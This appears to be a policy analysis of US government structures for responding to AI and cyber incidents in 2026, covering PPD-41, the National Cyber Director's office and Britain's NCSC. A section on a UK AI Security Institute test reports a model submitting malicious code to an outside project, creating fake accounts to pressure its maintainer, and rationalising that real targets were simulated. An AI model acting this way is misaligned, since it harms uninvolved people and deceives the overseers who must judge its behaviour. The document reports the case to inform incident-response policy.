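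Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. Three days later the White House changed the plan. Trump would nominate Davies for the permanent post, and Clayton would be acting director until the Senate confirmed her. Early news reports that call Davies the acting director are therefore out of date. *DNI Jay Clayton to double as acting cyber chief* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) cites a White House official who said that strong support for Davies had persuaded Trump to nominate her. She now works in the office as Clayton's senior adviser. Her nearly two decades of experience in technology, including senior posts at Siemens, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Unilever, answer the complaint about Cairncross's credentials.

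### Can Clayton legally hold these posts together?

Clayton can probably serve in an acting capacity. Geller attributed the switch to a rule that a nominee cannot hold the same job as an acting official. The rule comes from the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which makes an exception for someone who has already spent at least 90 days as the office's deputy. Davies had not. The act also lets the president choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for a different post, as it had Clayton. He can generally serve for 210 days after the vacancy began, until about the middle of June 2027, and longer while a nomination is pending.

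The act applies when an official dies, resigns or is otherwise unable to do the job, and lawyers disagree over whether that includes being fired. The conflicting accounts of Cairncross's departure could matter if someone challenged a decision that Clayton made as acting director. The White House's statement that Cairncross was stepping down would help Clayton's side. The office also makes few decisions that anyone outside the government could sue over.

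The 2004 law that created the Director of National Intelligence bars the director from also heading the CIA or another intelligence agency, but the National Cyber Director's office is not one. The law also says the intelligence director shall not be located within the Executive Office of the President, which includes the cyber office. This probably refers to where the intelligence director's own office belongs, in which case Clayton can take a temporary second job there. But Congress seems to have wanted some distance between the intelligence chief and the White House, and his appointment reduces it. His leadership of the AI task force raises fewer legal problems because the president assigned him that role and Congress did not create it as an office.

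Clayton now leads intelligence support under PPD-41, federal coordination on AI, and cyber policy. Combining the posts could speed up some decisions. For example, a National Cyber Director who wants to use secret intelligence to warn companies normally has to persuade the intelligence agencies, and Clayton already heads the office that coordinates them.

Clayton has also lost the people who were supposed to check his work. If the National Cyber Director's review of the AI risk strategy for national security agencies is still unfinished, he is reviewing a document that his own office helped write. The task force's group on the accord was meant to have two leaders from different offices, and he now holds both positions. Intelligence officials often want to keep a threat secret so they can keep watching it, while the cyber director has more reason to argue for telling the people at risk. With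 one person in both jobs, the two offices may never debate whether to disclose a threat.

His new posts did not give him command over the FBI, CISA, Treasury or Commerce. To stop Commerce from restricting another model, he would still have to persuade the secretary or go to the president.

### Weak powers, the wrong person or the president's habits?

Frazier mostly blames the weak powers Congress gave the office. Commerce's decision in June fits this explanation well, and so do the Biden years, when the office was secondary to the NSC staff even under a very different president.

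But formal power does not explain who had influence over AI in 2026. Bessent ran a powerful department but did not know that Trump would postpone the order he had promoted. Sacks, by then a former czar, stopped it by talking to the president. Clayton's task force displaced a statutory office despite having no basis in statute itself.

Those who blame Cairncross himself can point to his lack of a technical background and to reports that Bessent found him slow. A director with more expertise might have seen the danger sooner and had more authority in an argument with the Treasury. But Trump gave most of Cairncross's work to Clayton, a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and is not a technologist either. If credentials had been decisive, Trump would have been more likely to turn to someone like Davies in October.

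The third explanation is that Trump makes these decisions with whomever he trusts at the time. Frazier and his colleague Alan Rozenshtein call this "governance by phone call." It accounts for Sacks's success in May and for the number of jobs Clayton now has. It also fits Cairncross's career, though not perfectly. He was close to Wiles and left after Miller replaced her, but his influence had apparently begun to fall in October, when she was still chief of staff. Losing her protection may explain why he left, but not why Trump had already passed him over.

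The president's habits seem to best explain what happened in 2026, and the office had little protection against them because its statute was weak. These causes are hard to separate, since an adviser with no power of his own depends on the president's trust. The evidence on Cairncross's abilities is thinner and comes mostly from people who disagreed with him.

Later events could separate these explanations better than the anonymous accounts have:

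| If this happened | It would favor |
| --- | --- |
| The Senate confirms Davies, and she leads AI security policy under the present law | The person chosen |
| Davies is confirmed but also learns of major decisions after Trump has made them | Weak powers or the president's habits |
| An agency refuses the director's request even though the president openly supports it | Weak powers |
| Congress gives the director control over agencies' cyber budgets, and Trump still goes around the office | The president's habits |
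| A later president relies on the office without any change in the law | The president's habits or the person chosen |

Drafts of the June order and agencies' comments on them would also help, because they would show how much of the order came from Cairncross's office. Commerce's files would show whether anyone told him about the export controls before they took effect. These records may stay closed for years. The task force's February deadline will come sooner, and if the Senate has confirmed Davies by then, observers will be able to see whether she has any part in the decisions.

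## Which parts of the cyber division fit a frontier AI incident?

No public document names an agency to lead the response to an AI incident, so the first officials to hear of one would probably start from the existing rules for cyberattacks. How much PPD-41 would help them depends on the incident. Of the four cases below, the theft of a model and the planned biological attack are hypothetical. The weaknesses in cryptography and the British test that went wrong are real cases from 2026.

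### A foreign state steals a model

One Thursday night, hackers working for a foreign state use an engineer's stolen password to enter the network of an American AI developer. They copy the weights of its best unreleased model, which are the trillion learned numbers that make it up. The file is about one terabyte, so copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. The company's security staff notice the traffic on Friday morning and call the FBI.

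PPD-41 fits most of this well. The theft is a cyber incident because it is a loss of confidentiality, and a significant one because it is likely to harm national security. The attacker is the foreign state, and the affected entity is the developer. The FBI would copy the company's logs, trace the hackers and check whether an employee had helped them. CISA would help the company block the route the hackers used, and would warn other developers. ODNI would combine what the agencies know about the hackers and about their government's plans for the model. The FBI and Homeland Security could together request a Unified Coordination Group (UCG).

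Recovery fits less well. A hospital that has rebuilt its servers is more or less back where it was. But even if the developer rebuilt every server it owns, the foreign state would still have the model and could run it without the developer's safeguards or train it further.

After the first week, the most important job is to work out what the thieves can now do. If the model is good at finding flaws in the software that runs power plants, the plants' owners need to hear about those flaws before the thieves find them. The developer knows most about the model's capabilities, and NSA or CAISI may know something if they tested it. But PPD-41 does not make anyone responsible for this assessment. ODNI comes closest, because intelligence support includes helping to weaken an adversary's capabilities, but its analysts study foreign governments, not American models.

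### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a website or software update is genuine. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms.

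Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a different finding about possible weaknesses in the mathematics behind "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the two findings were unrelated, but many people confused them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, called the disclosure process "messy and confusing."

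The companies said only that they had promptly told "the US government." VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and CAISI in private conversations with the administration that began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If this is right, they went to the government's codebreakers and its model testers, neither of which has a lead role under PPD-41. It is not publicly known when CISA or the FBI found out.

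The weaknesses probably count as a cyber incident under PPD-41, whose definition can include an exploitable vulnerability. A bank that relies on a weak algorithm has such a vulnerability even if nobody has attacked it. There was no known attacker, so the FBI had little to investigate. The affected entity is also hard to identify, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the problem but every organization that used the algorithms was at risk. Warning those organizations is asset response, which is CISA's job. ODNI could try to learn whether a foreign government had made the same discovery.

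On December 2, the National Cyber Director's office, NSA and CISA said in a joint statement, posted by NSA, that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day NSA separately urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. NSA also published technical guidance listing cryptographic methods to remove.

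NSA seems to have led in practice. Besides writing the guidance, it asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their AI-powered cryptography research, and all three did, according to two unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

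NSA had the expertise to judge the mathematics, but it also had its usual conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers American banks may help it read foreign messages. The security expert Soghoian (2026) asked in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* whether NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

The government explained itself poorly. In its own December 2 notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information," according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile that description with the calmer joint statement.

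The two may be compatible. A spy can record encrypted military messages now and decrypt them years later, so a weakness that harms nobody this month could still matter for secrets that must last for decades. But officials had not made the difference clear, and rumors spread that AI was about to break encryption everywhere. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. By Saturday, a US official was giving the assurance in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) that "bank accounts are not being drained."

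Soghoian wanted NIST to speak for the government because it sets the civilian standards for cryptography. He also proposed briefing outside cryptographers and letting them talk. NIST posted a short statement on December 3, but it named no algorithms and seemed to address only the research Anthropic had already published. Having NIST speak makes sense because it doesn't spy on anyone, so the public has less reason to suspect that it is holding something back. But this would work only if NSA told NIST enough to answer questions.

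PPD-41 provides a forum, the Cyber Response Group, for settling what to say in public, but none for deciding whether three companies should stop a line of research, for how long, or who determines when they can resume.

### A British test that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in October 2026 that models had acted against people unconnected to its tests of hacking ability that July (AISI, 2026). In the worst instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm.

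Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives more detail from the institute's first report, published in August. On July 28, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They reviewed 122 runs of one exercise by several models and found ten in which a model had acted against outsiders on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model.

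This could count as a cyber incident, since malicious code in a project that other people use would put their computers at risk. It would not count as a significant one, because the code never entered the project. The affected entities are the maintainer and anyone else a model acted against.

It's much harder to say who the attacker was. The model took the actions, but prosecutors cannot charge a model. The institute ran the test, deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It acknowledged that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. Anthropic trained the model and later judged its behavior severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). But there is no sign that anyone at the institute or Anthropic wanted to harm the maintainer.

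An investigator who read only the model's reasoning during the attack might wrongly conclude that it had made an honest mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

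For the purposes of PPD-41, this incident is probably best treated as having no attacker. The institute could keep it from happening again by ending the runs and securing its systems, and Anthropic could do so by changing the model.

The FBI might still be useful at the start of an incident. If the maintainer had been an American who noticed the fake accounts before the institute noticed anything, he would have had good reason to think criminals were behind them. The FBI would have opened an ordinary investigation and perhaps traced the activity to a British government laboratory. Monaco's reason for giving the FBI the lead was that responders often cannot tell at first what kind of attacker they face. That reason is even stronger when the attacker may not be a person.

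CISA could have warned similar software projects, and ODNI would have had little to do. But PPD-41 does not make any agency responsible for asking whether the same model, or another one, would do this again elsewhere, or for passing on the answer. The institute published its investigation on October 23, almost three months after its staff noticed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, so a warning that went only to Anthropic's customers would have been too narrow.

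### A biological attack with no damaged network

A man with some laboratory training spends several weeks asking an AI model for help spreading a disease. The model refuses some of his requests and answers others. His sister finds his notes and calls the police, who find equipment in his garage. All the computers involved have worked normally, and nobody has stolen any data.

The man reached the model through the internet, but his conversations did not endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything on a network. His case is therefore not a cyber incident, no matter how many people he might have killed, and PPD-41 does not apply.

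The government could still respond. Federal law already makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to attempt to. The FBI would investigate and could get a warrant for the man's conversations with the model. The Department of Health and Human Services would help state and local officials find and treat anyone he had exposed. In this case the attacker is obvious, and the people at risk are those he meant to infect.

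The developer is a witness, and its product may have been part of the cause. Someone needs to find out whether the model told the man anything he could not easily have found elsewhere, and whether other users have asked for the same help. If so, the developer should block such requests quickly. If anyone can download the model, no developer can see the conversations or block them. FBI agents can ask these questions, but they would need help from CAISI or the Energy Department's laboratories to judge the answers.

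### Separate kinds of work, with named leads

Dividing responsibility by function works well in these cases, even though the three existing functions do not always fit. All three would be needed after the theft of a model. The FBI had little to do about cryptography, and ODNI would have little to do about a man in a garage, but an agency with no work to do can stay out.

The work missing each time is judging what the AI model can do, finding out whether other copies or similar models pose the same danger, and recommending how to contain it. This requires someone who understands AI models. A version of PPD-41 for AI could make it a separate line of effort.

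CISA could plausibly take on the work instead. Its asset response role already includes finding other entities at risk and assessing how damage could spread, and it could borrow experts from NSA and CAISI. It could probably order civilian agencies to disconnect a dangerous model, as it did with SolarWinds' Orion software.

That would be a good temporary arrangement because it needs no new directive, but it would be a weak permanent one. CISA is short of staff and had no access to Anthropic's first Mythos model. Asset response also starts with repairing the victim's systems, while an agency studying a dangerous model would start with the model, even if the victim's systems were working perfectly.

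Naming the lead agencies in advance is also worth copying. With cryptography, the companies went to NSA on their own, and NSA took the lead because of its expertise. That may have been a reasonable result, but the public could not know who was in charge or whose warning to believe.

In PPD-41, the White House also told the Justice Department and Homeland Security to keep a public fact sheet on how to contact the government about a cyber incident. This modest provision would be easy to reuse for AI incidents, and it would help AI developers, who have even more offices to choose from.

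### Companies inside the coordination group

The Unified Coordination Group is the part of PPD-41 that carries over most easily to an AI incident. Only the developer can change a closed AI model, see how people are using it or cut off a user, much as only Microsoft could change Exchange.

Other companies also matter. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's guidance on cryptography the day it came out, and Geo News reported that Google and Mozilla were speeding up their moves to stronger encryption. Both make browsers, and a browser maker can switch a large share of web users to a new encryption method without asking each of them.

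A developer may be helping to investigate itself, and the British test shows one way to handle this problem. Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses, which outsiders could compare. Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 had affected real people or organizations, while the institute counted ten out of 122 across several models. A UCG could likewise use a developer's logs and expertise while agency staff reached their own conclusions.

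PPD-41 already lets agencies choose which companies to invite, so none of this would require new wording. But the companies would have to agree to come, and they might hesitate if the 2015 sharing act lapses again.

### A severity scale that measures harm

The interests on the severity scale, such as public health and national security, are as relevant to AI as to hacking. The levels are harder to use because they combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be, and the top level also includes how soon it would come.

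For example, an official who considered the present danger from the cryptographic weaknesses might rate them 2, meaning that they may affect the country's interests. An official who imagined a foreign government using them against every bank would want to rate them 5, but that level requires an imminent threat. A bank could not tell from either rating how urgently to replace its encryption.

The British test would probably rate a 1 because it did no damage, but that rating would understate its importance. A model that attacks a stranger's project in a test might do the same while working for a customer who has given it much wider access. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks the situation is simulated. Officials cannot use the severity scale to record a failed attack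 as an important warning.

A better scale for AI would give each incident two separate ratings. The first would measure the harm the incident is likely to cause, as the present scale does. The second would measure how much harm the model could do if nobody intervened, given how many people can use it and whether anyone can still withdraw it. The stolen model would get a high second rating from the first morning, because nobody can get the weights back. The British test would get a low first rating and a higher second one.

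CISA's 2024 draft plan would also help a little, because it would let agencies work together on the weaknesses in cryptography at level 2 without first agreeing that those weaknesses were "significant."

### When the victim is also the source of the danger

PPD-41's deference to victims works for a hospital, which knows its patients and did nothing to cause the attack. A developer whose model has been stolen is also a victim, but the model it built endangers the rest of the country. The developer may not want power companies, investors or competitors to know how capable the stolen model is.

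Cybersecurity has a similar precedent in SolarWinds, which was both a victim and the source of its customers' infected updates. Neither CISA's order to disconnect Orion nor a public warning under PPD-41 required the company's consent.

This is a strong reply, so deference doesn't rule out using PPD-41 after a theft. But SolarWinds' software became dangerous because hackers altered it, and outside security firms could analyze the altered version and explain it. A frontier model can be dangerous without any tampering, and its developer may be the only organization that has studied it closely. In that case, the government would be deferring to the organization with the most to lose from a frank account.

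In the cryptography case, the companies consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when," but neither side represented the banks and hospitals that use the algorithms. Similarly, the victims in the Kaseya case had no say in when they would get the decryption key. There may be good reasons to keep a method of attack secret, but the people at risk still need enough information to protect themselves, even if those who found the weakness would prefer to wait.

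A sensible rule for AI would therefore still defer to outsiders, such as the maintainer in the British test. It would keep a developer's trade secrets confidential but would not give the developer the first say over warnings about its own model.

### Judging or stopping a model before harm

PPD-41 can cover an imminent danger or an unexploited flaw, so people overstate its limits when they criticize cyber incident response for starting only after something bad has happened. In the cryptography case, the government began work before any known attack. But PPD-41 does not direct anyone to search for dangers in advance, and it has no line of effort for judging whether a model is safe or for halting an unsafe one.

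One reply is that a directive on incident response shouldn't cover testing models before release, just as fire departments leave building codes to other officials. On this view, testing belongs in a separate scheme, such as the voluntary one that President Trump ordered in June, and gaps in that scheme are no reason to criticize the directive.

Unlike testing, stopping a model can be part of the incident response itself. If an AI agent is breaking into hospital networks, the developer may be able to end the attack by cutting off the account that controls the agent. The October guidance on control incidents does not specify which official should call the developer or what happens if the developer refuses.

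Another reply is that the government already stops AI work when it wants to. Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several other models, and he compared NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime." The clearest example is the pauses in cryptography research, which NSA apparently obtained by asking.

These episodes show that a halt is possible, but they are weaker evidence that the method is good. NSA has also proposed permanent rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

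People disagree about whether the pause was wise. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and a pause leaves less to steal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking. Soghoian answered that foreign companies would do the research anyway, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI also noted in their joint statement that American labs are not the only ones.

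Whether a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on how long it lasts and what defenders do with the time. According to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are about right, the pause has used up most of the lead. It could still be worthwhile if banks and governments replace their weak encryption in the meantime, but it would be hard to defend otherwise.

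The joint written recommendation on restarting a disrupted government network is one idea in PPD-41's annex that could help. Agencies could write a similar recommendation on whether a developer should resume a model or line of research it has paused, and leave the decision to the developer. The agencies would have to give reasons and set a date for reviewing the decision. A president could order this without Congress because it would bind only the agencies. Forcing an unwilling developer to stop would still require separate legal authority.

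### Does the incident need a computer network?

PPD-41's definition covers the stolen model and probably the weak cryptography, but it does not cover the man in the garage. This looks like a serious defect, because a dangerous model can help people do many things unrelated to network security.

The best reply is that the United States already has laws and agencies for biological attacks, as it does for fraud and bombings. These are organized by type of harm, so the FBI does not need a new legal category to arrest someone who is growing a pathogen. A definition that covered every misuse of AI would also include thousands of ordinary crimes, and agencies would soon argue over which were really about AI.

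This reply is convincing about who should lead the response to a biological attack, but it doesn't cover the questions about the model, which would go unanswered if every agency regarded them as someone else's job. One way to fill the gap without broadening the definition of "cyber" would be to let biological, criminal and cyber responders keep their own rules but give them all the right to call on the same team of AI specialists. That team would need its own trigger, such as evidence that a model had materially helped to cause serious harm, or had acted against people without its user intending it.

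The NSPM-11 definition of AI incident response would not be a good trigger, because the model the man consulted had lost neither performance nor data. The October guidance's definition of a control incident would cover the British test but not the man's case, because he was the user and intended the harm. A usable trigger would have to cover both misuse by people and unintended action by models.

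### Which elements carry over

| Element of PPD-41 | Judgment | Reason or change needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate lines of effort | Usable if changed | Add a line for assessing and containing the model |
| Leads named in advance | Usable if changed | Keep the FBI, CISA and ODNI for cyber incidents, and name a lead for the model itself |
| Coordination group that can include companies | Usable | Agencies can already invite developers, but should check a developer's account of its own model |
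| Severity scale | Usable if changed | Rate the model's potential for harm separately from the harm in this incident |
| Deference to outside victims | Usable | They still have the best claim to decide who learns of their losses |
| Deference to the developer | Unsuitable when its model is the danger | Protect trade secrets, but do not give the developer first say over warnings |
| Waiting for an incident or a known flaw | Unsuitable as the only safeguard | Test models under a separate scheme, and add a way to request and review a halt |
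| Definition based on computer networks | Unsuitable as the only trigger | Leave biological and other attacks with their present leads, and let them call on AI specialists |

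## Would a single responsible office do better?

Naming a lead for each kind of work would still leave several agencies sharing responsibility for an AI incident. Congress or the president could instead make one office responsible for all of it. That office could receive every call about an incident, tell agencies what to do, or be the one Congress blames afterwards. It could have any of these roles without the others, and the proposals differ mostly in which roles they would give it.

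### The case for keeping the work divided

Giving a job to another office does not move the people who know how to do it. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, raised this objection to President Trump's June executive order in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Mehta and Williams doubted that the right offices would lead the work, because the order put the Treasury Department in charge of the vulnerability clearinghouse and gave only consulting roles to the offices with much of the government's cyber expertise. Their doubts were reasonable, since the White House later announced the clearinghouse without specifying who would run it from day to day.

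Another argument is that a hacked company will be more candid with a technician than with someone who could charge or fine it, since it may have ignored a known flaw or lost patients' records. PPD-41 weakens this protection by telling agencies to notify one another quickly. Colonial Pipeline doesn't fit the argument well either, since it called the FBI and not CISA. But Colonial had nothing to do with the crime and wanted the criminals caught. A developer whose AI agent has broken into a hospital has more to fear from an investigator, because the developer may be a suspect. Separating technical help from investigation is therefore probably more valuable for AI than it has been for cyberattacks.

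Division also keeps intelligence agencies out of domestic regulation. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police, subpoena and law enforcement powers, partly out of fear of a secret police. A regulator normally has to publish its rules and give reasons that a company can challenge in court. NSA reportedly got three companies to pause cryptography research by asking them privately, so there was no published rule for anyone to challenge.

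The best recent evidence for dividing responsibility is that one agency's troubles did not disable the others. CISA lost about a third of its staff, and ODNI decided to dissolve its cyber center, but the FBI's joint task force appears to have continued. If Congress had put all of this work in CISA, the dispute over the agency's contacts with social media companies would probably have damaged criminal investigations too. But the remaining agencies cannot always take over the lost work. Companies received fewer alerts from CISA even though the FBI was still operating.

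### The case for one owner

When many participants are involved, each can assume that another is handling an awkward problem. Horizon found that, within the White House alone, the national security adviser reviews the joint AI security strategy and the budget office helps lead the policy on AI in classified systems. The vice president's office generally takes part in AI policymaking, although neither of Trump's June documents gave it a formal task. Yet nobody is publicly assigned to lead the response to an AI incident.

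A single office would close the gaps within its own responsibilities, but it would create new ones where they meet those of other agencies. If someone used a model to plan a biological attack, an AI office would still have to agree with the FBI and the Department of Health and Human Services on who does what.

Having one place to call would help companies, but it does not require putting one office in charge. A 911 operator can send police or an ambulance without running either service. Federal agencies could share a phone number and a reporting form while keeping their separate jobs.

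Accountability is a better reason to have a single responsible office. In the Kaseya case, several agencies agreed to delay giving victims the key to their files, and no single official had to answer for the result. An official who expected blame for both a ruined investigation and weeks of lost business would have had to weigh one against the other. But that official would also have more reason to hide mistakes. CISA withheld its report on weaknesses in the phone networks from the public for four years, and there is little reason to think a larger agency would have been more open.

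The case for a single office also rests on speed. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argued that the government will find future AI risks harder to handle ad hoc. By their account, companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and the administration then struggled to settle on a policy. Frazier expects models to move faster than ordinary negotiations among agencies.

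The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models in June show what can go wrong when one department decides alone. Commerce moved quickly, but Americans it had not meant to restrict also lost access. An official from CISA or NSA might have spotted the problem beforehand, or at least asked how the company could tell foreign users from American ones.

### Britain's single front door

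In October 2016, less than three months after President Obama issued PPD-41, Britain opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It brought together several organizations that had given separate advice, so that companies and public bodies would have one place to go. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to NSA, and its staff can draw on secret intelligence when they help a victim. It combines much of the work that CISA does in the United States with intelligence support.

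Britain leaves the FBI's job of investigating and arresting hackers to police forces and the National Crime Agency, not the centre. The centre has tried to reassure victims who fear regulators. In a 2023 agreement with Britain's data protection regulator, it promised not to pass on what an organization told it in confidence without first seeking that organization's consent.

The single point of contact also doesn't lead the response to every incident, because the lead depends on the incident's size. Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* describes six categories, from a national emergency down to a local incident. Law enforcement leads the response to category 5, such as an attack on a small organization that could affect a larger one, and local police lead in category 6. A small company may therefore end up dealing with the police whichever office it calls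 first.

The number of cases suggests that people use the centre, but not that it makes Britain safer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), the centre received 1,727 tips in the year to August 2025 and supported the response to 429 incidents. It classed 204 of those incidents as nationally significant, compared with 89 a year earlier. The total had fallen by one, so the caseload became more serious but not larger. Of the 204, 18 were "highly significant", up by half from the year before. More attacks could overwhelm even an excellent agency, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the centre.

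As the figures show, the British design does have the advantage that one body rates incidents on one scale and publishes the totals. American agencies also share a severity scale, but officials announced no rating even when the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide.

There is also some support for keeping the centre close to the intelligence services. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. He said that about 75 percent of them were probably linked to foreign states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Responders who deal mostly with foreign states have good reason to work alongside intelligence staff.

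The strongest evidence against a single point of contact comes from Britain's public spending auditor. More than eight years after the NCSC opened, the National Audit Office warned in *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* that poor coordination within government was jeopardizing its defenses. It called the roles of the organizations at the center of government, including the NCSC, "insufficiently understood." PPD-41 was meant to fix the same kind of confusion in the United States.

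One reason is that the NCSC never took charge of the government's own networks. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) explains that a group in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, leads on government security. The group works with the NCSC and a separate digital office, while each department is responsible for its own systems. In March 2024, departments lacked fully funded plans to fix 120 of the government's 228 outdated IT systems, and a better single point of contact would not have provided the money.

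Companies can ignore the NCSC's advice, just as they can ignore CISA's. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had fixes. In 2025 the NCSC publicly asked for a new policy agenda because efforts to deal with insecure technology had stalled. Its chief technology officer argued that companies knew how to build secure products but didn't have enough commercial reason to do so. The government has since said it will consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

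Outside experts are also worried. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) questioned whether British strategy was moving fast enough, and Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) called for decisive action. They criticize national policy more than the decision to have one centre.

The centre and the rest of the government have begun to use AI for defense, which is a more favorable sign. Martin described a four-week pilot, Project DROMOS, which officials extended to live government networks. It found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. The centre now plans to spend £70 million on a new unit that will search for flaws across the economy, and £60 million on the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. It is clear who will run this search, whereas the Trump administration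 left that unclear for its clearinghouse. But finding hundreds more flaws will help only if departments have the money to fix them, and many could not pay to replace the old systems they already knew about.

Even Britain gave this office only part of the work on AI. The government set up its AI Security Institute outside GCHQ, so the people who test frontier models work for a different organization from the people who help victims of hacking.

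### "Primary responsibility," on the trade model

Frazier wants Congress to strengthen the National Cyber Director by borrowing from the law on the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements. The State Department led these negotiations through the 1950s. Congress worried that diplomats were letting foreign policy drive trade decisions, and in 1962 it created a special trade representative in the Executive Office of the President. Congress and President Jimmy Carter later added staff, money and duties. By the end of the 1970s, the representative had "primary responsibility" by law for developing trade policy and coordinating how agencies carried it out.

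Frazier would give the cyber director primary responsibility within the Executive Office for national cyber strategy, and lead responsibility for responding to emerging cyber risks. The director would also check that agencies' rules did not conflict with one another.

This language could have prevented the confusion after SolarWinds, when senators could not tell who was leading the response. It would also have given Chris Inglis, the first director, a stronger claim to lead than Anne Neuberger, whose job on the NSC staff overlapped with his. The power to check rules might have helped even more, because companies face dozens of separate requirements to report cyberattacks.

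Making one office responsible probably would not have stopped Commerce in June. The department relied on its own export control law, and a general phrase about responsibility would not clearly override it. The change also would not have led to the Kaseya key's release any sooner unless Congress had removed the ban on directing investigations. Removing that ban would be dangerous, because a White House official could then tell the FBI which hackers to pursue.

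The other new risk is that agencies would wait for an absent director. The office has gone months at a time without a confirmed one. Under present law, CISA and the FBI could carry on as usual during a vacancy, but they might hesitate if someone else had "lead responsibility" for the response.

The comparison with trade has another weakness. Foreign governments need to know who can negotiate for the United States, so they have their own reasons to deal with the trade representative. Hackers do not need anyone to negotiate with, and companies already have contacts at several agencies.

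### Control over budgets

Some members and staff of the now-closed Cyberspace Solarium Commission continue its work in a project called CSC 2.0. They want the director to have more authority over agencies' cyber spending. Frazier quotes their warning that the present arrangement leaves federal resources "missing, fragmented or duplicative." The director can already review budgets but cannot change them. Congress has given the director of the White House drug policy office a somewhat stronger role, certifying whether agencies' drug control budgets are adequate.

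Such a power might have fixed the 2018 cyber strategy, since agencies had not identified the resources for most of its activities. It might also have made agencies pay for better records of activity on their networks, which investigators badly needed after the SolarWinds hack.

A single responsible office would not have saved CISA from its cuts. The president's own administration made them, and a director who works for the president could hardly have blocked them. The office's power could even have made things worse by giving a White House angry with an agency another way to cut its funding.

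### A hub for information

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes something between a single office and the present arrangement. ODNI would become the government's "fusion point" for information on AI risks. The Commerce Department's CAISI would contribute what developers and outside evaluators report, and ODNI would pass usable warnings to CISA and other defenders. Rosen and Covino also want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

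The proposal would add an emergency council that would meet when an AI incident passed a set level of severity. The council could quickly bring in outside experts whom the government had already vetted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would also develop warning signs that a dangerous capability was near, with responses agreed in advance, such as tighter export controls.

A hub like this might have given CISA more information about Mythos, even without access to the model. The council could have helped in December, when officials described the weaknesses in cryptography in conflicting terms. Agreeing on responses in advance could also have made Commerce's June decision less sudden.

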